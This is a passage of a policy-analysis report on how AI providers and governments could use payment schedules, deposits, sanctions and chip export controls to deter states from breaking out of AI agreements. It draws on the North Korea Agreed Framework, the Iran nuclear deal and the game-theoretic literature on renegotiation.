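The models so far treat the benefit as a steady stream that never ends. Real packages may come in a few large pieces, such as a shipment of chips or ten annual grants, and the recipient may soon have received much of the package. As with a one-off payment, benefits already delivered can't deter breakout, so deterrence depends on what the provider has yet to deliver and can still stop.

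### Flows, durable goods and irreversible transfers

A *flow* is a benefit that the recipient uses up as it arrives, such as fuel, an annual payment or access to a model on the provider's computers. The provider can stop a flow at any time, so all of its future benefits count as leverage.

A *durable good*, such as a chip or a data centre, keeps working after delivery. The provider can withhold only the upkeep, spare parts and software updates that it still has to supply. Suppose a data centre is worth 30 a year for five years if the provider maintains it. With δ at 0.9, it is worth 123 on the day it opens. Without maintenance it still yields 30 in the first year, but the yield then falls by 20% a year, which makes it worth 86. The provider's leverage is the difference, 37. If G is 100, a provider that counted the full 123 would think it had deterred breakout when it had little more than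 a third of the leverage it needed. Its leverage would be smaller still if another firm could supply the parts.

Chips that need regularly renewed licences work more like flows. Small yearly shipments also leave more to withhold than one large shipment.

A provider cannot take back an *irreversible transfer*, such as engineering knowledge or a downloaded copy of a model's parameters. It can still offer one in exchange for an equally irreversible act, such as the destruction of a large cluster. If a downloaded model becomes obsolete within two years, the provider keeps some leverage because it can withhold the successor.

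### A schedule that runs out

Suppose a provider promises ten yearly payments of 20 in return for lasting restraint. δ is 0.9, G is 100 and the detection lag is one year, so a violator keeps the current payment and loses the rest. In the first year, the nine later payments are worth

20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 110.3.

| Payments left, including the current one | Value of the payments at risk | Enough to deter? |
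|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110.3 | Yes |
| 9 | 102.5 | Yes |
| 8 | 93.9 | No |
| 5 | 61.9 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

Deterrence lapses in the third year, when the provider has made only two of the ten payments.

This calculation compares immediate breakout with permanent compliance, so it applies to an opportunity that will not return, such as a temporary lead over a rival. If the recipient could gain the same 100 in any year, it would do better to collect all ten payments and break out in year ten, because it would lose 10 for each year it waited but receive another payment worth 18 today.

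A provider that expects breakout in year three or year ten may refuse to start paying. Suppose breakout would harm it by 200, and each payment costs it as much as the recipient gains. The ten payments cost 130 in present value, so they would be worth making if they secured lasting restraint. But if breakout comes in year three, the provider will have paid 54 to postpone the harm by two years, which is worth only 38. If breakout comes in year ten, it will have paid 130 for a postponement worth 123. This schedule therefore can't secure lasting restraint, even though both sides would gain from it.

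### Weighting rewards towards the future

The provider can fix much of this by paying later. Suppose it pays nothing in year one, 11.1 in each of years two to nine, and 111.1 in year ten. The payments at risk are then worth 100 in every year up to the ninth, so the schedule deters for nine years instead of two. It also costs less, with a present value of 100 instead of 130.

The final payment is worth the same as 11.1 a year forever, which is the smallest yearly benefit that deters breakout when the lag is one year. The provider could make restraint last beyond year nine by paying that yearly benefit indefinitely instead of the final payment.

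Becker and Stigler (1974) developed the same idea for officials who might take bribes. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, they proposed paying enforcers enough extra that they would not risk their jobs for a bribe. Suppose an officer will serve two years, can take a bribe of 10 in each, and has a 20% chance of being caught and losing the job along with that year's extra pay. In the final year, the officer has only that year's extra pay to lose, so it must be 50. In the first year, the officer could also lose the next year's 50, which is worth 45 at a δ of 0.9, so an extra 5 is enough. To recover the cost, Becker and Stigler suggested charging an entrance fee, which could be 50 in this example. The officer would earn it back by staying honest.

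*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) studies a company that invests in a country able to seize its assets. In its model, investment starts too low and grows over time, while the company's expected future returns decline. Thomas and Worrall's 1990 working paper explains that a known final period would prevent any investment, just as a known final year can unravel a treaty. With no final period, the company can delay paying the country its share. As those payments come closer, the country has more to lose by seizing the assets, so the company can safely invest more.

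Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms spread their investments over time, even when this was inefficient, so that they would have something new to offer when host governments pressed them. Firms can also choose technology that is hard to run without outside help. A provider of AI infrastructure could likewise build a data centre in stages and keep control of its maintenance.

Paying later also makes a deal less attractive to a state that signs only to collect the early benefits. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) study a seller who may plan to "take the money and run", and find that later payments and growing trade volumes can prevent this.

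The disadvantage of the later-weighted schedule is that the recipient must trust the provider for longer. After five years, the recipient has received 63% of the value of the even schedule but only 34% of the value of the later-weighted one. If it believes there is a 5% chance each year that the provider will stop paying for good, the even schedule loses 16% of its value and the later-weighted one loses 26%. The payments at risk in the first year of the later-weighted schedule are then worth 74, so the provider would have to promise more.

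The promise of a large final payment is the least credible. Nothing stops the recipient from breaking out after receiving it, so the provider gains little by paying. A promise to keep paying 11.1 a year is more credible, because each year's delay is worth 20 to a provider that would lose 200 from breakout.

A provider that could replace its partner at no cost would do so before the later, more generous terms began. Ray responds that other potential partners might see this and punish the provider, or that finding and training a replacement might be costly. In an AI treaty, the provider can't replace China or the United States with another country, but it can still stop paying. Ray also notes that the promise of better terms disappears if the two sides bargain again each period with the same relative strength. If a treaty's benefits were renegotiated every year, it could therefore lose the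 advantage of paying later.

### Deposits that a violator forfeits

An entrance fee that the payer earns back works like a deposit. A recipient could place money with a third party, receive the income from it while complying, and forfeit the money after a proven violation. With a one-year lag, a deposit of 111.1 puts 100 at risk, and the amount at risk does not shrink as payments run out. Alongside the ten equal payments, the recipient would need a deposit of only 6.8 in year three but 111.1 by year ten.

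If the deposit earns a normal return, the main cost to the recipient is the risk of losing it unfairly. A 2% annual chance of wrongful forfeiture costs about 2.2 a year, which the provider might have to add to the benefit. A poor country may also be unable to raise the deposit.

The provider would be a bad holder of the deposit because it could profit from declaring a violation. A neutral bank would be better, especially if independent inspectors decided whether a violation had occurred and any forfeited money went to a development fund. One precedent is from 1981, when the United States transferred almost $8 billion of Iranian assets to an account in the name of Algeria's central bank at the Bank of England, to be held until Algeria confirmed that Iran had released its American hostages. That account had to hold the money only briefly, but an AI deposit might have to last for decades, and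 few institutions would seem neutral to both the United States and China. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022, so China might fear losing a deposit over an unrelated dispute.

The provider could also make later payments more credible by depositing them in advance with a neutral holder. The recipient would then have to trust the holder instead of the provider's future governments. The deposit could also be something other than money, such as chips. A recipient could keep some of its permitted chips in a third country and use them over the internet, knowing that it would lose them after a violation.

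### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The *Agreed Framework*, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994, combined yearly benefits with a large later reward. North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities, which could produce plutonium for weapons. In return, it would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of two new light-water power reactors was ready. The target date for both reactors was 2003.

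The two sides also staggered their obligations. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past nuclear activities once a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived. It would finish dismantling its old facilities only when the new reactors were complete.

The oil roughly replaced the energy North Korea lost by shutting down its nuclear plants, according to Manyin's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2005). It therefore mostly offset a loss from restraint, and much of the net economic reward depended on the light-water reactors. But North Korea was to repay the cost of those reactors over 20 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

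The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, was responsible for both benefits. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tonnes of oil by July 1999, costing about $222 million. Deliveries were irregular for the first three years because KEDO was often short of money. A statement in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 105-652* put KEDO's debt at $47 million and noted that North Korea had begun maintenance at its plutonium separation plant in response to the delays.

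The reactors fell much further behind. Builders working under a $4.2 billion contract poured the main foundations only in August 2002, according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*. Two months later, the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which could provide another route to a bomb. American officials had testified soon after the signing that secret nuclear activity would end US obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

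The position in late 2002 was as follows:

| | Delivered | Still owed |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | About $500 million worth | 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was ready |
| Reactors | A prepared site and foundations | Both working reactors, including the key nuclear components |
| North Korea's obligations | An eight-year freeze on plutonium facilities | Full inspection and dismantlement |

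KEDO suspended oil shipments from December 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its plutonium facilities. KEDO suspended construction a year later and ended the project in 2006.

North Korea kept the benefits it had already received. It had burned the oil, and Manyin reports that it refused to let KEDO remove some equipment from the building site. According to Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*, South Korea and Japan held on to important reactor parts they had not yet sent. But delayed delivery was expensive for the providers too. KEDO's members had contributed about $2.4 billion by the end of 2004, most of it for reactors that never produced any electricity.

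On paper, North Korea still had a great deal to lose in 2002, but the value of the promised reactors depended on when, and whether, they would be completed. In June of that year, the Congressional Research Service reported that completion was unlikely until well after 2010. With an annual discount factor δ of 0.9, a reactor worth 100 on completion is worth 90 if it is one year away and 35 if it is ten years away. The ten-year reactor is worth only 17 if the recipient also thinks there is just an even chance that the provider will finish it.

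North Korea had grounds for such doubts. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the full powers of the presidency to replace the reactors or oil if the arrangements failed, but only with Congress's approval. In 2002 American officials wanted the inspections to start early because they could take three to four years. North Korean officials were reluctant, partly because they feared the United States would not complete the reactors, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

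The freeze on plutonium is the best evidence that the deal worked. Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, concludes that inducements succeeded with North Korea while threats and sanctions led to escalation. A History News Network essay blames the United States for the collapse, arguing that the country got what it most wanted at the start and then failed to keep its promises. Manyin describes critics of the deal who point instead to the uranium programme, which North Korea pursued while still receiving oil.

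The case fits several explanations. North Korea may have intended to build a bomb whatever it was offered, or it may have started the uranium programme as insurance because it doubted that the reactors would come. It may also have expected to keep the programme secret and collect the benefits anyway. Outsiders would need to know much more about its leaders' decisions to tell these apart. The loss of the oil also doesn't clearly show the effect of revoking a benefit, because China's fuel shipments nearly doubled in the two years after the cut-off, according to Manyin.

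Faster construction might not have saved the deal either. Working reactors in 2003 would have made the United States and its partners more credible, but the largest promised reward would then have been a durable good, already delivered. The providers could have withheld only the fuel, spare parts and technical help that the reactors still needed.

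## Benefits already withdrawn and the sanctions paradox

A benefit that the provider has already withdrawn can't deter breakout any more than one it has already delivered. Three separate claims about sanctions are easy to confuse here:

- A state that has already lost a benefit cannot lose it again, so further violations cost it nothing more.
- States impose sanctions most readily on adversaries, which make the smallest concessions. This is the sanctions paradox.
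- States that would give in to sanctions usually do so at the threat, so the sanctions that go ahead are mostly the ones that fail.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an ally can run out of things to lose, and an adversary can refuse to give in while it still has a lot to lose.

### What the recipient still has to lose

Suppose a benefit is worth 12 a year, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and breakout is worth 100. The benefit has a present value of 120, so the recipient complies. The provider then ends the benefit over an unrelated trade dispute. If the recipient does not expect it to return, restraint is now worth nothing while breakout is still worth 100, so the recipient breaks out. The result is the same if the provider ends the whole benefit in response to a minor violation.

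The provider can keep some leverage by matching the withdrawal to the violation. Suppose the recipient gains 30 from the first stage of a breakout and 70 from the second. If the provider withdraws 4 a year after the first stage, the recipient loses 40 and still has 80 at risk, so it would lose more than it gains at each stage. Withdrawing all benefits after the first stage would also deter a recipient that calculates correctly, but one that misjudged the provider and went ahead would have no benefits left to lose by continuing.

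This qualifies the earlier argument for complete revocation, which was based on an analogy with employers who dismiss shirkers instead of cutting their pay. A dismissed worker can do the firm no further harm, but a state that has lost its benefits can still build the forbidden AI.

*The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999) compares two nuclear cases that differ in how much the United States could still withdraw. In 1975 American intelligence found that South Korea was seeking the components of a nuclear weapon, including a plant to reprocess spent fuel. The United States threatened to stop loans and loan guarantees worth about $500 million, or 3.4% of South Korea's gross national product, along with $275 million a year in military aid. By January 1976 South Korea had cancelled the plant.

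In 1993 the United States threatened sanctions against North Korea, but it had no trade or aid to suspend because it had kept comprehensive sanctions on the country since the Korean War. It needed other countries to apply the pressure, and eventually offered the oil and reactors of the Agreed Framework. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* similarly argues that cutting foreign aid usually costs the sender much less than cutting trade, so a state that already gives aid can make a more credible threat.

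### Why adversaries concede less

The two Koreas also differed in their relations with the United States, and Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, models the effect of such differences. A *sender* threatens to cut off economic exchange unless a *target* makes a concession. Both consider what they would lose from the cut and the prospect of future disputes. A target that expects more conflict with the sender worries that the sender will use the concession against it and make further demands. The sender has a similar concern about its own position, so it may accept losses if the target loses more.

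A small numerical version, simpler than Drezner's own model, reproduces the pattern. Suppose each state counts a fraction k of the other's gains as its own loss, and the same fraction of the other's losses as its own gain. Let k be 0.1 between allies and 0.9 between adversaries. Sanctions cost the target 20 and the sender S. The sender prefers sanctions to backing down if 20k is greater than S. The target will concede at most

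(20 − kS)/(1 + k).

| Cost of sanctions to the sender | Allies | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sender threatens, target concedes up to 18 | Sender threatens, target concedes up to 10 |
| 15 | Sender does not threaten | Sender threatens, target concedes up to 3 |

Drezner predicts the same four results. When sanctions cost the sender much less than the target, allies make large concessions and adversaries make moderate ones. When the costs are closer together, the sender does not threaten allies, and adversaries make minor concessions. The sender therefore gains most from allies, whose relative position worries it least.

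Drezner opens the book with two contrasting cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq did not withdraw until a coalition used force. In 1991 the United States refused Israel $10 billion in loan guarantees unless it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories, and a new Israeli government agreed the following year. The cases fit the model, but the demands also differed, since giving up conquered territory is a much larger concession than freezing construction.

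The size of the demand matters for AI because a state can't easily give up only half of a breakout. In the table, a demand that would lower the target's payoff by 15 succeeds against an ally if sanctions lower the sender's payoff by 1, but against an adversary it leads to deadlock. Restraint is also a concession that a rival might exploit later, since the state that accepts it may fall behind in military technology.

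States that expect conflict are also less willing to offer rewards. Drezner argues that a sender will offer an adversary an inducement only after trying coercion, because the benefit could strengthen the adversary in a later dispute. Yet in data on American uses of aid from 1950 to 1992, 26 of 30 offers to democracies succeeded, as did 25 of 38 offers to other states. Drezner attributes the difference to democracies' greater ability to make credible promises and reveal what they are doing. The United States presumably made offers where it expected them to work, so the figures do not show how well an average offer would do.

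### The successes that leave no sanctions behind

Sanctions can appear to fail even when the policy behind them works. Suppose a sender threatens 100 states, of which 60 would rather give in than suffer sanctions. Fifty give in at the threat, and ten hold out, hoping the sender is bluffing. The sender then imposes sanctions on the remaining 50, and those ten give in. A researcher who counted only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20%, although the policy worked on 60 of the 100 states.

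This *selection effect* is hard to measure because governments often keep threats secret. In the most widely used data on sanctions at the time, only five of 116 cases ended at the threat stage. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) therefore examines disputes over trade, labour standards and environmental protection, where American procedures put threats on record. It covers 195 cases and counts a case as a success only if the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

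| Subject of dispute | Cases | Success when the threat was enough to end the dispute or the sender went no further | Success when the sender imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environment | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

In 69% of the cases, the United States threatened sanctions but did not impose them. The difference in success is statistically significant overall, though in the trade figures alone it falls just short of significance at the 10% level. Some environmental targets gave in within days of the first sanctions, apparently once they realised the threat was real.

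These disputes involved lower stakes than nuclear weapons or frontier AI. Drezner responds that higher stakes may make all sanctions less successful without changing the tendency of successes to come early, which is plausible but can't be tested with these data.

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) uses a broader dataset, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, which covers 1945 to 2005 and includes security disputes. Of 625 threats, 134 (21%) succeeded. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining cases, and 93 of those (33%) succeeded. Threats seem to do worse than imposed sanctions here, the opposite of Drezner's result.

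Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies count cases. Drezner's success rate for threats leaves out cases that went on to sanctions, while Morgan and Kobayashi's includes them. Applying Drezner's method to Morgan and Kobayashi's cases gives a success rate of 39% for threats (134 of the 340 disputes that stopped at the threat), compared with 33% for imposed sanctions. Threats still succeed more often, but by about 7 percentage points instead of 25.

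Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether bargaining explains the pattern. In the game they used, only weak targets would give in to sanctions, and tough ones would not. A weak target sometimes holds out in the hope that the sender will back down. If a target holds out even though sanctions would hurt it badly, it is probably tough, so the sender should be less inclined to impose them, but in the data senders were more likely to do so. The game also predicts that threats succeed more often when the issue matters greatly to the sender, but in the data they succeeded less often.

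Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to pay little attention to each other, and suggest studying sanctions as a form of law enforcement instead. This is a problem for any model where a recipient complies because it anticipates the provider's response. But their measures are rough, because they treat security disputes as the ones that matter most to senders, and these are also the disputes where targets are least willing to give in. The result casts more doubt on the detailed predictions of bargaining models than on the basic idea that states avoid foreseeable losses.

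Evidence on nuclear weapons supports that idea. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, American sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have failed to stop existing ones. States that depended on American trade and protection had the most to lose, so most of them did not start programmes. Most of those that did were less dependent on the United States, which is why the sanctions it actually imposed look so ineffective.

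According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. Other changes may have contributed to the decline. A state that depends on the United States is often under US military protection too, so it may feel less need for a bomb.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), identifies an exception to the rule that sanctions fail once a programme has begun. Using Pakistan and Taiwan as cases, it finds that a credible threat can halt a programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. A provider should therefore state its conditions before a recipient invests in breakout. If the recipient has already invested because it underestimated the chance of losing its benefits, correcting that mistake can still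 help.

### Restoration is a new inducement

After withdrawing a benefit, the provider can regain leverage by promising to restore it. The promise is a new conditional benefit and must satisfy the same incentive constraint as the old one. The new benefit may also have to be larger, because the recipient has seen the provider withdraw once.

If G is 100 and the recipient's δ was 0.9 before the provider left, a benefit of 10 a year was enough to deter breakout. If the recipient now sees an additional 20% chance each year that the provider will leave again, its δ falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the required benefit rises to 28 a year. A recipient that has already completed part of the breakout may need even more.

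Restoring a benefit can also reward the violation. Suppose a violation yields 30 once and the provider suspends a benefit of 12 a year for two years before restoring it. The recipient loses 22.8, so it still gains 7.2 overall. A three-year suspension raises the loss to 32.5, which is enough to deter the violation. But if the recipient expects the provider to offer 15 a year after those three years to get a new agreement, the increase is worth another 21.9 and the recipient again gains by violating. Other recipients may notice this. Drezner makes the same objection to offering South Korea more aid in 1975, because the extra reward would have followed a secret weapons programme.

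The provider could refuse to improve its offer, but the refusal is hard to believe if a completed breakout would harm it far more than improving the offer would. It can instead restore benefits only if the recipient undoes the violation. If the recipient must give up 20 of its gain of 30, even a two-year suspension is enough to deter it. A state can export or dilute forbidden uranium under inspection. It can also destroy AI chips, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy of a forbidden model.

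### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear activity in exchange for relief from sanctions (Reuters, *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*, 2026). It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Sanctions relief began in January 2016. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the main limits when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions.

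Iran kept to the limits for about another year. It still stood to gain from the deal, because European governments were trying to preserve some trade and a later American president might return to it. Suppose the remaining benefits were worth 2 a year, the lost relief another 12 a year, and breakout 100. With δ at 0.9, Iran would keep waiting only if it saw at least about a 22% chance each year that the relief would resume for good.

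In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits on both its stockpile and its enrichment level. It resumed enrichment at the underground Fordow site that November, and began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. By moving in steps, Iran could put pressure on the other parties while keeping something to trade for renewed relief. It may also have wanted the technical progress for its own sake, now that restraint brought so few benefits. The timing is consistent with both explanations, and with the argument that withdrawing benefits weakens the incentive for restraint, but it does not prove that Iran would have kept the limits indefinitely if relief had continued.

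Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. Another war began in 2026, and that June the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement. Its draft text required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently.

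A provider that grants relief through a waiver can let the waiver lapse after a violation. But a waiver also reminds Iran of 2018, when relief ended even though Iran was complying. The more easily a provider can withdraw a benefit, the more it has to reassure the recipient that it will do so only for the agreed reason.

The wider package included much more than a return to the old terms. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) describes a route back to the market for Iranian oil, 60 days of talks on a permanent settlement and discussions of a $300 billion reconstruction fund. The talks had still not settled the matter on 10 November, when *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying the broadcaster Al Arabiya, said that the two sides might soon reach preliminary agreements under a proposal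 to limit enrichment to 3.67%.

Iran accepted the same limit in 2015. Bell and Tretter (2023) predicted that the United States would have to "pay more" for nonproliferation deals, and the proposed fund is consistent with this. The comparison is not exact, because the 2026 package also has to end a war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

How far Iran would undo its violations also remains in dispute. Its security chief has repeated that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting the uranium inside Iran would lengthen the path to a weapon, but Iran would keep the material and its experience of enriching to 60%.

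### What chip controls leave to threaten China with

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department eased part of the policy by starting to consider export licences case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits under those rules.

The United States can't threaten to withdraw chips that it already refuses to sell. It can threaten to stop licensing the H200, or to restrict other trade such as parts and servicing for chipmaking equipment, though this would also hurt American firms. For the most advanced chips, it can only offer access that China does not have.

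Suppose full access to American chips is worth 12 a year to China and the part now licensed is worth 3. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the threat to end licensing puts 30 at risk. An offer of the other 9 a year is worth 90 if China fully trusts it, which brings the total to 120 and deters a breakout worth 100. If China believes there is only a 40% chance that the United States would deliver, the offer is worth 36 and the total falls to 66, which is too little to deter the breakout.

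The purpose of the controls makes such an offer harder to believe. IGCC's *Between Power and Promise* describes recent American measures against Chinese firms as attempts to undermine an adversary's economic and technological capabilities. If China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, the controls give it no reason for restraint. To turn them into an inducement, the United States would have to say which controls it would lift in return for which limits, and accept that China would gain computing power.

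China also differs from the cases in which threats have worked best. It is a rival of the United States, so Drezner's model predicts modest concessions, and it depends much less on American support than South Korea did in 1975. Drezner's lecture slides for MIT Seminar XXI, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, describe great powers as the states most able and willing to resist sanctions.

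The slides also list Japan in 1941 as a warning. The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan then had less trade left to lose by going to war and a stronger reason to seize oil elsewhere. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

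## Whether the provider would cut off the benefits

Most of the calculations so far assume that a provider ends the benefits once it has found a violation. A recipient may doubt this, because revocation often hurts the provider too. The *revocation probability*, written ρ, is the chance that the provider goes through with it. A violator still gains G but loses the later benefits only with probability ρ, so the incentive constraint becomes

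b ≥ G(1 − δ)/(ρδᴸ).

With G at 100, the discount factor δ at 0.9 and a detection lag L of one year, the smallest yearly benefit that deters breakout is 11.1 if revocation is certain and 22.2 if the probability of revocation, ρ, is 0.5.

Halving ρ doubles the required benefit at any discount factor. Lengthening the lag from one year to three raises it only from 11.1 to 13.7 when δ is 0.9. A provider in a stable treaty therefore gains more from making its threat to cut off the benefits believable than from inspecting faster. When δ is 0.7, the two matter about equally.

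The formula also assumes that the provider makes a single, permanent decision about whether to cut off the benefits. If the provider instead had a separate 50% chance of cutting them off each year, a benefit of 12.2 would be enough. The higher figure of 22.2 applies when the provider's reluctance is lasting, for example because its companies depend on the recipient's market.

### The provider's choice after a violation

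As with small violations, the provider compares what revocation would achieve from then on with what it would cost. Let K be the present value of what the provider would lose by revoking. This includes revenue, influence over the recipient and cooperation on other issues, minus whatever the provider saves by no longer supplying the benefit. Revocation has a chance r of bringing the recipient back to restraint, which would prevent further harm of H. It may also deter other recipients, which is worth W to the provider. The provider revokes if

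rH + W ≥ K.

Suppose the provider earns 6 a year from selling model access to the recipient, worth 60 in present value. If the provider revoked access, the recipient would end other cooperation worth 20, so K, the provider's total loss from revocation, is 80. Revocation has a 30% chance of returning the recipient to restraint, which would prevent a harm of 200. Each other recipient could also cause a harm of 200 by breaking out, and seeing the revocation would lower its chance of doing so by five percentage points.

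| Violation | Other recipients watching | Value of restored restraint | Value of deterring others | Does the provider revoke, at a cost of 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | None | 60 | 0 | No |
| Reversible | Four | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Irreversible | Four | 0 | 40 | No |
| Irreversible | Ten | 0 | 100 | Yes |

If the recipient has already trained a forbidden model and hidden copies of it, cutting off the benefits cannot restore restraint. The provider would lose 80 and gain nothing from this recipient. It might even prefer to keep supplying benefits to retain some influence over a state that now has powerful AI. The threat to cut them off is therefore least believable against a completed breakout, the violation the provider most wants to deter, unless enough other states are watching.

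A recipient rarely knows K exactly. If it knows that revocation is worth 100 to the provider but thinks K is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, then ρ is 0.5.

K also depends on the kind of benefit. Stopping a cash payment of 10 a year saves the provider 100 in present value, whereas stopping a profitable service loses it income. Access to an already trained model looked attractive in earlier examples because it costs the provider little to supply. But that also means the provider saves little by ending access, so its threat to do so is less credible.

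### Why both sides might prefer to forget the violation

Even a provider that intends to revoke the benefits may change its mind after a violation. Under the grim trigger, each side in the earlier prisoner's dilemma then gets 1 a year, but would get 3 if they returned to cooperation. Either could propose overlooking the violation and cooperating again. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that threats of this kind are implausible when players can talk to each other. If both believe that cooperation is possible, they are unlikely to give it up for good because one of them cheated once. A recipient that expects this will not be deterred by the threat.

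Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players never reach a point where both would rather switch to what the same equilibrium prescribes for other circumstances. In practice, this means the punishment has to hurt the violator but not the side that imposes it.

The prisoner's dilemma allows such a punishment. Suppose the recipient breaks out for one year and gets 4 instead of 3. The next year it returns to restraint while the provider delivers nothing, which gives the recipient 0 and the provider 4. Then both cooperate again. The provider gets more during the punishment than in normal years, so it has no reason to resume the benefits early. The recipient gains 1 in the first year and loses 3 in the second, so the punishment deters breakout if δ is at least one third.

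The recipient must also be willing to serve the punishment. If it refuses, it gets 1 that year instead of 0, but the punishment starts again and delays its return to a payoff of 3. Refusing is also unprofitable if δ is at least one third. The grim trigger had the same threshold, so the chance to renegotiate does not raise the threshold in this game. In a companion note, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit the economist Eric van Damme with this result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

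In an AI agreement, a violator could close its forbidden project and comply for a year without benefits. The provider would gain from the violator's restraint and save the cost of supplying the benefits. If supplying them is profitable, however, suspension also hurts the provider, and the violator would have to offer something more, such as paying for the access it did not receive. This method also works only if the violation can be reversed, because a state that keeps a forbidden model has not returned to restraint.

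In other games, threats are harder to sustain. Farrell and Maskin examine two firms that agree to limit output and share the highest possible joint profit. The agreement can survive renegotiation only if each firm gets more than a ninth of the profit. If the firms compete by setting prices, each needs almost a third. A firm with a tiny share has little to lose, and its partner cannot reduce that firm's profit without giving up some of its own. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no threat survives renegotiation. An AI bargain that gives nearly all the gains to one side might have a weakness similar to that of a lopsided agreement between firms.

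Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and fixed it by requiring slightly stronger conditions. The arithmetic above confirms the prisoner's dilemma example directly, without relying on that proof.

Whether the provider would cut off the benefits also depends on how the two sides would negotiate after a violation. Miller and Watson model these negotiations explicitly and find that what the players can achieve depends critically on their relative bargaining power. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own concept is right for games with more than two players, because a smaller group could strike a new deal by itself. In a coalition of AI providers, for instance, one member might quietly resume deliveries while the others continued to withhold them.

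### The promise that benefits will continue

A recipient also needs to believe that it will keep its benefits if it complies. Suppose the provider reviews the arrangement when the detection lag ends. It ends the benefits with probability ρ if the recipient has violated and with probability φ if the recipient has complied. (δ still covers every later risk to the bargain.) If the opportunity to break out will not return, the constraint becomes

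b ≥ G(1 − δ)/((ρ − φ)δᴸ).

A provider that cuts off 90% of violators and 40% of compliant recipients must offer a benefit of 22.2 to deter violations. A provider that cuts off 50% of violators and no compliant recipients must offer the same amount. If violators and compliant recipients are equally likely to be cut off, no benefit is large enough.

In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) argues that the United States must keep supplying the benefits in a nuclear deal for as long as the deal lasts, or it gives the other side an excuse to cheat. Volpe also describes a dilemma for states that use a nuclear programme to extract concessions. The more they threaten to build a weapon, the harder they find it to convince others that concessions will bring restraint. Providers whose benefits are easy to withdraw, such as the sanctions waivers offered to Iran, have trouble convincing the recipient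 that restraint will keep the benefits coming.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could give rivals a more demanding assurance, by convincing them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. "Restraint" here concerns how a state uses AI, not whether the state develops it. A provider that offers a security guarantee would have to make a similar promise.

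The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, penalties that look large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, new leaders with different intentions may take office, and existing ones may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

In one of Patell and Guest's models, a leading state pledges not to exploit its future dominance and loses m if it breaks the pledge. A rival then decides whether to attack before the leader becomes dominant. If the rival holds back, an aggressive leader can later gain V by exploiting its dominance, so it keeps the pledge only if m is at least V. If V is 500 and breaking the pledge means losing 50 in reputation, an aggressive leader will make the pledge, wait until it is dominant and then break it. Nor can a leader prove good intentions by spending money in advance, because an aggressive leader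 has even more to gain from avoiding an attack and would spend just as much.

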